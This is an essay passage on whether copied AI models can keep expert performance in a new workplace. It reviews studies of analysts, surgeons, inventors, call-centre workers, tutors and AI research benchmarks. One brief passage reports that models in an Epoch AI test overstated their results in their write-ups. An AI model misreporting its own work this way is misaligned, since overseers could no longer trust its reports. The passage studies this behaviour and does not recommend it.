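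The data follow analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996 (described in Groysberg and Nanda 2004, an earlier version of the paper). The stars were analysts whom professional investors ranked highly in a magazine's annual poll. A poll measures reputation as well as skill, so an analyst could fall in the rankings because her new bank had fewer salespeople promoting her research.

The analysts' moves weren't random, either. Banks may hire analysts away after an unusually good year, and the next year would probably be more ordinary wherever they worked. That can't easily explain why the decline depended on which firm they joined, but analysts whose careers were already getting worse may have accepted jobs at weaker firms. Teams that agree to move together may also be unusually good.

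Heart surgeons allow a cleaner comparison because many operate at two or more hospitals within the same few months. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations she had recently done there, but not significantly with the number she had done elsewhere.

Their working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), gives the details. It covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. Most surgeons were contractors, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians around them were usually a single hospital's own staff. Huckman and Pisano related p, the probability that a patient died in hospital, to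 the surgeon's recent practice:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bH + cE + controls

H is the number of bypass operations the surgeon did at that hospital in the previous quarter, and E is the number she did at other hospitals. The controls account for how ill the patient was. The estimated coefficients are −0.0111 on H (b) and −0.0007 on E (c). Ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, and ten more elsewhere with less than 1% lower odds.

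The estimate for practice elsewhere is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% lower odds to 9% higher, so experience at other hospitals may help somewhat. But chance would not easily produce such a large gap between the two estimates.

In 1995, one surgeon lost one of his 143 patients (0.7%) at his main hospital and five of his 74 patients (6.8%) at another. Huckman and Pisano chose him because the contrast was stark, but with so few deaths, luck could account for much of it. The average effect was far smaller. They calculated that a typical surgeon who did 60% of her operations at one hospital and 40% at another could cut her death rate from 3% to about 2.7% by doing them all at the first. If every Pennsylvania surgeon had worked at only one hospital, about 12 fewer patients would have died each year, out of nearly 600.

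A surgeon might do better at her main hospital because she knows its staff and equipment, or because a hospital that earns a lot from her gives her its best nurses. To separate these explanations, Huckman and Pisano controlled for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, a rough measure of her influence. The benefit of practising at the same hospital shrank by about a fifth, and the gap between practice there and practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. They favour familiarity as the main explanation, but call the evidence for it "preliminary" in the published abstract (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009).

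The difference between the explanations matters for AI copies. An owner could make a copy familiar with a hospital by giving it records and practice runs, but a thousand copies can't all have influence over who gets the best nurses.

How much expertise moves with the expert also varies by trade. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists, massage therapists and chefs can take their expertise with them, along with their devoted customers. The studies of analysts and surgeons therefore don't show how much performance other kinds of experts would lose by moving.

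### Losing a partner

The evidence from analysts who moved with teammates suggests that much of what an expert needs from her workplace may be a few particular people. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, tested this using American patent and tax records. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and the same number of patent applications. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the dead inventors to 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

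The two groups had similar earnings and patents until the death, then gradually diverged. After eight years, the inventors who had lost a partner were earning about 4%, or $7,000 a year, less than the others. They also had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

The loss was concentrated among survivors who had worked with the dead inventor for longer, more recently, or on a larger share of their own patents. Jaravel and colleagues found that survivors' patents fell by 9% overall, but by about 3% when they excluded patents the dead inventor had worked on. Most of the lost output was therefore work that the two would have done together.

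Survivors lost more income when the dead partner had been a higher earner, so the partner's talent explains part of the loss. But inventors also lost income after the death of a partner who earned about as much as they did. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that most of a partnership's special value builds up as people learn to work together, because a good match from the start would not explain why longer collaborations were worth more.

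Colleagues at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor suffered no loss, and even produced slightly more patents afterwards. This counts against Collins's view that expertise belongs to a whole community, although it doesn't refute it. Jaravel and colleagues point out that a colleague may be important to the work and still cause no lasting loss if the firm can replace her. Co-inventors' loss was about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company, so they lost more than knowledge about one employer.

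When a partner dies, the inventor loses everything the partner knew and could do, as well as the pair's way of working. The study therefore overstates what an inventor would lose by changing employer but staying in touch with the partner. Patents are also an incomplete measure of what inventors produce.

A firm that copied only one member of a successful pair would risk losing part of what made that person productive. But it could copy both, as Patel proposed, and the original pair would keep working where they were, whereas a bank that hires a whole team of human analysts takes them from another bank.

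Copying the pair preserves the partnership only if the owner also copies whatever the two have learned about each other, including any notes from their working sessions.

### Why good methods spread slowly

Companies have similar trouble spreading expertise between their own units. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, found that one unit often performed twice as well as a comparable unit, and sometimes ten times as well. He asked why the weaker units didn't adopt the stronger units' methods.

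He surveyed people involved in 122 attempts to transfer a method within eight large companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. The methods ranged from software development procedures to ways of accounting for costs. For each attempt, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already used the method, the unit trying to learn it, and a third party. He received 271 replies.

Managers usually blamed poor motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of other people's ideas. Szulanski used a statistical method that finds the combination of possible causes most closely related to a combination of reported difficulties. A larger weight means that a cause contributes more to that relationship:

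| Possible cause of difficulty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipients lacked the background to understand and use the method | 0.53 |
| Nobody was sure why the method worked | 0.34 |
| The two units had a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipients lacked motivation | 0.18 |
| The source unit lacked motivation | 0.05 |

This is useful evidence that office politics isn't the only cause of difficult transfers, but it has weaknesses. The same people rated both the difficulties and their possible causes, so someone who remembered a transfer as miserable may have rated everything about it poorly. The companies had instructions to favour difficult transfers, but the survey largely missed abandoned ones. Because many respondents left questions blank, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 replies, though a second analysis of 142 replies ranked the same three causes highest. Szulanski warned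 against inferring causation from a survey like this. The call-centre experiments in the next section are better suited to testing causation.

Ownership can also affect whether knowledge spreads. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one chain but were owned by ten franchisees. The cost of making each pizza fell as a store gained experience. Experience at one store also lowered costs at other stores with the same owner, but not at stores with different owners.

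Since every store had the same parent company, what the staff learned probably went beyond the chain's standard instructions. But it may not have been tacit. An owner has good reason to tell all her managers about a cheaper way to work, and much less reason to tell another franchisee. Stores with the same owner may also have been more alike to begin with, which would make a lesson from one more useful in the others.

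Copies of an AI model working for businesses that keep their notes private would be in the same position as stores with different owners.

The pizza stores also lost the benefit of their experience quickly. Researchers have struggled to show that staff turnover explains this kind of loss, though it seems an obvious reason. An AI model would not lose its skills in this way, because they are stored in a file of weights.

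### Knowledge that stays in the plant

At one car factory, new workers benefited from most of what earlier workers had learned. Levitt, List and Syverson used detailed records of the defects in each car to study an assembly plant as it began building new models. Defects fell steeply in the early weeks. When a second shift of workers started later, they began at close to the quality that the first shift had reached.

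*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013) concludes that workers at the car plant it studied were important for discovering improvements, but that most of the resulting knowledge did not stay with them. The plant had systems for measuring and correcting problems. For example, once a worker has reported that a door often comes out misaligned and an engineer has adjusted the machine, the next worker can fit doors properly without knowing there was a problem.

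This result comes from one plant, and car companies design assembly lines so that new workers can learn each job quickly. The second shift may also have picked up some tips from the first. We shouldn't expect the same result from a team of surgeons.

Still, the study complicates the location objection. Part of the expertise did lie outside the workers, as the objection claims, but that made the workers easier to replace. A copy of the first shift's best worker would lack most of what the plant had learned, but she would do well if she worked in that plant.

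Whether a workplace helps or hinders a new copy therefore depends on how its knowledge is stored. At the car plant, newcomers benefited from adjustments they didn't have to understand. At the hospitals, surgeons apparently had to practise with the local staff and equipment before they got the full benefit. The bank's payment system is somewhere in between. The two-hour delay protects the bank even if the copy running the system doesn't know its purpose, but the copy might remove the delay if someone asks it to make the system faster.

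A new site doesn't have the adjustments made at the old one, so its owner has to reproduce them. Intel's Copy Exactly! policy was a way to do this without first working out which adjustments mattered.

### Unexplained results in job programmes

Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* uses statistics to make a broader argument, a version of the acquisition objection. It draws on a review of 102 randomised trials, with 668 effect estimates, of programmes to help people find work through job placement, support for the self-employed, vocational training or wage subsidies. On average, the effects were not statistically significant, but they varied enormously.

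The reviewers found that features such as a programme's length, whether it included mentoring and the state of the local economy explained about 30% of the variation. The Brookings article argues that the other 70% comes from tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill of the people who run the programmes, rather than from measurement error and missing variables. It concludes that generative AI, which learns from documents, can't replace these people yet.

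Skilled staff probably make a difference. A good job adviser may know which employer will hire someone with a criminal record, and no trial report would mention it. But the unexplained remainder includes everything the reviewers failed to measure, and many things other than staff skill could account for it.

The most basic is chance. Even if every programme worked equally well, trials with a limited number of participants would produce different estimates. In a simple case:

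variation in estimates = variation in true effects + variation from chance

Suppose that the estimated effects on employment have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. Chance would then account for 4² ÷ 5², or 64%, of the variance. If programme features explained another 30%, only 6% would be left for everything else, including tacit knowledge. These numbers are invented, but reviewers can do the same calculation with the standard errors from real trials. The Brookings article doesn't give the result of such a calculation.

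Trials may also measure different outcomes, or the same outcome after different lengths of time. A variable such as "mentoring" can cover both a weekly meeting and an occasional phone call. Participants differ in ways that a review can't capture, and one town may have a new factory that is hiring while another has just lost one. Some of the missing information could be explicit, such as a staff manual that the researchers never collected.

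A better test would assign jobseekers to advisers at random and track each adviser's results. If the same advisers kept getting better results, that would be evidence of skill. Researchers could then give the best advisers' written methods to the others. If most of the gap remained, tacit knowledge would be a much more plausible explanation.

Even then, a model might still be able to learn the skill. Models can learn from examples of good and bad decisions, as the medical students did with their X-rays, whereas the article assumes that someone must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can use it. The article also quotes ChatGPT agreeing that it can't acquire tacit knowledge as a person does, but this is weak evidence because a model's description of itself may only repeat what people have written about models.

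### From people who move to models that copy

Most of the reasons that methods spread slowly between people don't apply when an owner duplicates a model. The new copy has the same background knowledge as the original, so it has the preparation needed to use what the original knows. Nobody has to work out why the original is good at its job. Duplication also doesn't require a good relationship between the two copies, a willingness to share, or time away from work to teach. Szulanski's three largest barriers and both of his motivational ones therefore don't affect this step.

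The same problems arise when the copy arrives at the bank. It needs answers from people who know the payment system, and they may be busy, dislike dealing with it, or not realise which facts it needs. Motivation could matter more here than in the companies Szulanski studied, because an engineer who expects a copy to replace her has a good reason to withhold what she knows.

The human studies give only a rough idea of how much output copies might lose in a new workplace. Suppose that each of a thousand copies produced 15% less than it would have in its original setting, like the inventors who had lost a partner. Together they would still do the work of 850, so losses of this size would not support the claim that copying experts is impossible. The assumption about tokens per working day matters much more, because it can change the estimated workforce more than 30-fold.

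In some jobs, though, extra copies can't make up for lower quality. By the formula from the study of surgeons, a surgeon with no recent operations at a hospital would have about 43% higher odds of losing a patient than one with the average of 32. That would raise the 1.8% risk in the working paper to about 2.6%. This stretches the formula, since few surgeons in the data were complete newcomers. Still, a hospital would not accept the extra deaths just to get a hundred such surgeons for the price of one. It might accept them during a shortage, or if the alternative were a human surgeon who was just as new.

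All the experts in these studies also had a functioning workplace. The analysts had clients and assistants at their new banks, and the surgeons had full operating teams. The results therefore measure what an expert loses by moving from one such workplace to another. A copy with a login but no colleagues who will answer its questions could lose far more than any of these experts did.

People also recover from a move by learning on the job. The analysts who moved between equally capable firms were performing normally again after two years, and the surgeons improved with each quarter's practice. A copy could recover faster if it can read ten years of records in an afternoon and learn from what a hundred other copies have tried. But without continual learning, it improves only as far as its notes and records allow, so if those are poor, it could still be making a newcomer's mistakes in its third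 year.

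## Experiments on passing expertise to other people

Analysts and surgeons partly choose where they work, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in performance the move caused. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who learns from whom. Some have done so in call centres, where managers already record each worker's output.

### Sales agents who asked each other for advice

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-week trial in 2017 at an American company whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to people who call in. The company assigns calls at random within each division, so no agent gets better customers than her colleagues for long. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

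The researchers randomly divided 653 agents into four groups, keeping each manager's team together, and gave every agent a partner. In one group, partners met early in the week. Each agent described her hardest recent call, asked her partner for advice and wrote down the advice on a worksheet. Pairs who handed in their worksheets got a free lunch where they could keep talking. In another group, pairs competed for weekly prizes worth about $50 by raising their joint revenue per call. A third group had both the meetings and the prizes, and the fourth had neither.

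Revenue per call rose by 24% among agents who only had the meetings and by 13% among those who only had the prizes, compared with agents who had neither. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the trial ended, agents who had held meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more, while those who had only competed for prizes were back to normal. The published version of the paper gives a more conservative figure for the gain from meetings, at over 15%.

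The prizes probably made agents try harder for a month, whereas the meetings seem to have taught them something. Agents paired with an above-average seller gained almost twice as much from the meetings as those with a weaker partner, which would be unlikely if the worksheets had only made people reflect on their own work. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle or what to do when a customer fails a credit check, and the rest contained only encouragement, such as "stay positive". Agents who wrote down specific advice also had the largest lasting gains, though they may simply have been more conscientious.

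The lasting gain was about half the gap between agents at the 25th and 75th percentiles. So a good part of what looked like talent was knowledge that a colleague could explain in a few conversations. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which had stayed unspoken because nobody had asked. Agents knew who the best sellers were and thought their help would be valuable, but one said an "intimidation factor" had put her off asking.

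This counts against the transfer objection even for people, at least in a job where a useful trick can be written on a worksheet. But each good seller could advise only one partner at a time.

### An assistant trained on the best support workers

Software can advise every worker at once. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses in text chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies that only the agent could see, and she could edit or ignore them. It also suggested links to the company's technical documents.

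The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. The company had too few trainers to introduce the assistant everywhere at once, so agents on the same team got it in different months, and 1,636 of them had it by the end. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare each agent with herself before and after, while using her colleagues to allow for busy and quiet months:

problems solved per hour = agent's usual level + month effect + experience effect + β × assistant

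The variable "assistant" is 1 in months when the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.30 problems an hour, a 15% gain over the base of 1.97.

The gain went almost entirely to weaker and newer workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Workers with over a year's experience finished each chat slightly faster but solved no more problems an hour. These experienced workers and the most skilled fifth also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New recruits with the assistant were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that recruits without it took eight to ten months to reach.

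The assistant sometimes crashed, and agents had to work without its suggestions. During these outages, agents who had started using it a month earlier were hardly faster than before they had it. Agents who had started three months earlier were noticeably faster than before, but only if they had usually followed its suggestions. These estimates are rough because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, but they suggest that some agents had learned from the assistant and were not just copying its answers.

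Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the unstated habits of the best workers. Its makers had trained it on past chats labelled by how well they went and by whether the company rated the worker a top performer. Top performers do things that nobody had turned into rules, such as asking more questions before diagnosing a problem. The assistant helped novices most and top performers little, as we would expect if it passed on habits that top performers already had. Weaker workers' messages also became more like those of stronger workers, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

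Other explanations also fit much of this evidence. The assistant's links gave agents explicit knowledge that they might not have found themselves. Chats got 14% shorter for fairly uncommon problems and about 10% shorter for the most common ones, and a good search tool might achieve the same. The agents' English also became more fluent, especially in the Philippines, but a language model can write fluent English without being trained on support chats. If hundreds of agents use suggestions from one model, their messages will grow more alike whoever the model learned from. A cleaner test would give some agents an assistant trained on top performers and others one trained on average workers.

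Managers also gave the assistant first to agents who were already performing better. Comparing each agent's performance before and after getting the assistant deals with most of this problem, and a small randomised pilot, in which 22 agents had the assistant, produced gains of a similar size.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat about a return, refund or delivery. Customer-service agents with access to it worked faster and got better ratings from customers, and the weakest agents again gained most. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant had not helped agents solve more problems.

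Alibaba's best agents did worse with the assistant, both in their ratings and in how often customers came back. These agents used it less than others, so Ni and colleagues found no sign that they trusted it too much. The agents handle several chats at once. Those who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer in the later stages, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

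I think the two studies together show that a model can learn much of how competent support workers talk, and some of what they know, from records of their work. That counts against the acquisition objection for support work. The evidence that the model learned the best workers' skill at diagnosis is weaker, and the Alibaba result gives some reason to doubt that it did.

### Explanations drawn from what experts do

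A support agent learns from the assistant one suggestion at a time. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tests whether a model can instead write down the experts' method as general advice, and whether that advice helps novices more than the experts' own account does.

The task was to reply to a child who had just made a mistake in maths. Earlier researchers had collected 700 online tutoring conversations that ended in such a mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's alternative for each. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the strategy's purpose.

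For the new study, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 320 of the conversations and extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them different guides. The 456 people in the final sample each replied to five mistakes made by children. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared the scores with those of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

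| Guide given to novices | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 0.46 |
| Three-step framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Eight steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 |

Novices who spent a few minutes reading the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts, and half a point better than novices with the framework from the interviews. But what they learned was fairly modest. Most of the guide's advantage over the interview framework was in scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily have been chance. About 60% of the replies from novices with the eight-step guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with 40% of replies from novices whose guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations.

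The expert tutors could surely have said that they start by praising the child. Their framework listed encouragement as only one of many possible strategies, so a beginner could easily miss it. The model identified a habit the experts hadn't thought to stress, which is useful, but this isn't the kind of knowledge that Polanyi thought nobody could put into words. The form of the guide also mattered, since the model's advice was no better than the experts' when the model's had to fit into three steps.

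Nobody measured whether children learned more from these replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of them. The tutors agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o about which replies were caring, but less closely about which were useful. Still, the method needs only records of experts at work, which many firms already have.

Workers may be less willing to leave such records once they know what the records are for. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, surveyed 1,039 American workers. More than 80% said their expertise in dealing with clients and managing projects went beyond what their firm had documented. As part of the study, some participants watched a video explaining that employers can train AI on data from monitoring their staff, while others watched a similar video that left this out. Those who learned about the training said they would be less willing to document their work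 or record a demonstration of it. The effects were mostly small, and the experiment measured only stated intentions. A worker whose own job was at stake might react more strongly.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

Support chats and tutoring replies are text, so a model can show a novice exactly what a good one looks like. Laboratory work is a harder test because the novice has to turn the model's words into physical movements.

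Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of hands-on biology tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

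So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the results on individual tasks suggest there was one. But the trial does show that a chatbot from 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. The physicists who tried to build a TEA laser from articles had the same trouble, even though they, unlike the people in this trial, were experts in related techniques.

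Newer models might do better, particularly if they can watch through a camera and point out a mistake the novice hasn't noticed. A novice who types her questions can only ask about what she sees, and she may not recognise what matters. Visitors to a laboratory with a working TEA laser had a similar advantage over people who had only read about the laser.

### Where the next experts would come from

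If AI takes over beginners' work, fewer people may become experts for models to learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) describes a subtler version of this problem, in which every beginner still has a job.

In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and a novice who works beside an expert ends up exactly as skilled as she is. The most skilled experts therefore pass their methods on to several successors each, while the least skilled find no novices they can profitably hire. This raises the general level of skill with each generation. If each expert employs n novices, output grows in the long run by a factor of

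n^θ

per generation, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

If machines take over some of the routine tasks, output jumps because the machines do those tasks better. But each top expert then needs fewer novices, so some novices go to work for weaker experts, learn less and later teach less. In Ide's illustrative example, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5, so growth per generation drops from about 30% to 10%. Output is 68% higher at first, but within three generations it is slightly lower than it would have been without the machines.

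The loss happens because novices can only pay for their training by working. If they could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay the best experts to keep them on. Ide also shows that the result can reverse if automation saves top experts enough time to run more projects. They may then take on more novices in total, which would spread their skills faster.

Ide's model shows how AI could move novices to weaker mentors, but there is little direct evidence so far that this has happened. The model also assumes that tacit skill can pass only from one person to another, contrary to the copying argument. If an AI model had the best expert's skill, its owner could copy it without any novices. The problem Ide describes is most serious when AI can do beginners' work but still depends on human experts for the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed an early sign of this. The best support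 agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, although their own replies were slightly better, so the next version of the assistant would have fewer original answers to learn from.

### Teaching people and copying weights

In all the trials with AI, the model taught or advised people. This is harder than copying the model, because the skill has to pass through words and practice, as in any human handover. A novice's failure at the laboratory bench is therefore weak evidence about whether a second copy of the model would be as good as the first. People also take what they have learned with them when they quit, and industry estimates suggest that about 60% of call-centre workers do so each year.

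Advising a person is easier than replacing her, however, because she still does everything the model can't. The support agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they received and could ignore the bad ones. The software also made no suggestions when it had too little relevant training data, and in normal times 30% to 40% of chats got none. A copy working alone would have to handle those chats too. A 15% gain for human agents therefore doesn't show that the assistant could have done their job. Finding that out requires giving a model the whole job.

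## Tests of whether AI models match experts

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, which came close to giving them a whole job. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An employer who used the index to choose which model to copy would have missed this large difference.

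An average of 82% doesn't mean a copy can do 82% of an employee's job. If a report has a few wrong numbers and nobody knows which ones, someone has to check every number.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

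The implications of such failures for the copying argument depend on what the model was missing. If it lacked skill, it would have failed even with every relevant document, which supports the acquisition objection. If it lacked context, such as a fact that only Epoch AI's staff know, the failure supports the location objection, and a note might fix it. A model can also lack standards, meaning that it can't tell when work is good enough. A guide for new staff could explain local standards, such as how much evidence Epoch AI wants before it publishes an estimate, but it wouldn't much help a model that can't tell a strong analysis from a weak one.

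The models preferred their own work even though they could see the better version, so the problem seems to be mostly their standards. Copying would make this worse, because a second copy checking the first one's report would probably approve it.

The contractor comparison is relevant to the location objection because a contractor knows the trade but hasn't spent years at Epoch AI, which is roughly the model's position. The comparison covers only one task, though, and Epoch AI's work on data centres relies heavily on satellite images and permits, which an outsider can read as well as an insider.

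### Research taste as a measured skill

Research taste is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It is a good test of the acquisition objection because researchers find it hard to explain how they make these choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this skill by measuring how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results once someone else has chosen the problem.

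They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They published one example they hadn't used, in which the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good text in each language. Zulu counts as much as Mandarin, although the pool contains over 100 times as much Mandarin. Someone with taste might guess how many times the model can usefully train on the same Zulu pages, instead of using hours of computing time to find out.

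The person or model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. Since everyone has the same coder, being a fast programmer is no advantage. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The main measure is:

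compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

Both numbers are the hours needed to reach the worse of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with the worse score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the experts, though by an uncertain margin. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03.

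This result is awkward for the acquisition objection, since Anthropic now has a good deal of experimental judgement in a file.

The experts were specialists but new to these particular problems. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, knowing only roughly what the task would be. Someone who had worked with the same data for a year might have done better than both the experts and the model.

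The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no sign of speeding up. So most of the recent progress has come from reaching an expert's result sooner rather than getting much better results than an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by how original they were. None contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature, whether it came from a model or an expert. Most of the experts' submissions combined published techniques, and a fifth just tuned a known recipe. A problem that someone can make good progress on in 40 hours of chip time may not require invention, so we can't learn much from TasteVal about whether people are better at it.

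The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice with different random starting points gives slightly different scores. The strongest human contestants measured this variation first and then ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. The standard it lacked is easy to put into words, and an instruction to repeat promising experiments might fix much of the problem.

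The skill also depends partly on how people run the model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, though the confidence interval is also consistent with no improvement.

They then hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0 knew that its work would be scored, but not how, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts knew the rule. But real researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, and a model that needs to be given one would be less useful to copy.

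### Handing over a whole research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left much more for the model to decide. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

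Reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the other agent's few attempts to detect changed data failed, it concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

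Missing context probably doesn't explain most of this. The agents could search the web, and the authors had helped set budgets they thought sufficient for the question. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They exceeded the conference's nine-page limit even though they had been told about it, which looks like a failure to keep track of instructions over several days.

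The agents also had trouble with standards. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which did not accept any draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews mentioned many of the flaws that the human experts thought most damning, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Like Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim and still played stupidly, they had the criticism in words but didn't recognise which parts meant they should start again.

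The agents also seem to have lacked skill. When a promising idea failed its first test, they rarely thought of a better test or a new way to frame the question. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting stuck on an early conclusion.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures, so the result probably wasn't specific to one model.

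Opus 4.8 is an older model than Opus 5.5, but that doesn't explain the difference from TasteVal either, because Opus 4.8 had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, close to the expert baseline. The same model could nearly match experts at choosing experiments for a fixed goal and still produce a paper that experts rejected outright. The experts also differed between the two tests. Those in TasteVal were new to their tasks, while the reviewers had spent months on the question they were grading.

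Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Fable 5's figure may be misleadingly low because Anthropic limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention.

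Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task. So GPT-5.6 Sol probably lacked an idea that someone could have explained to it. The newer models had the idea but couldn't get its full benefit, much like the physicists who read about the TEA laser.

### The people behind METR's time horizon

The best-known comparison between models and skilled people is METR's time horizon. METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The usual way to do this is to fit a curve of the form:

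p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, because t measures the person's time.

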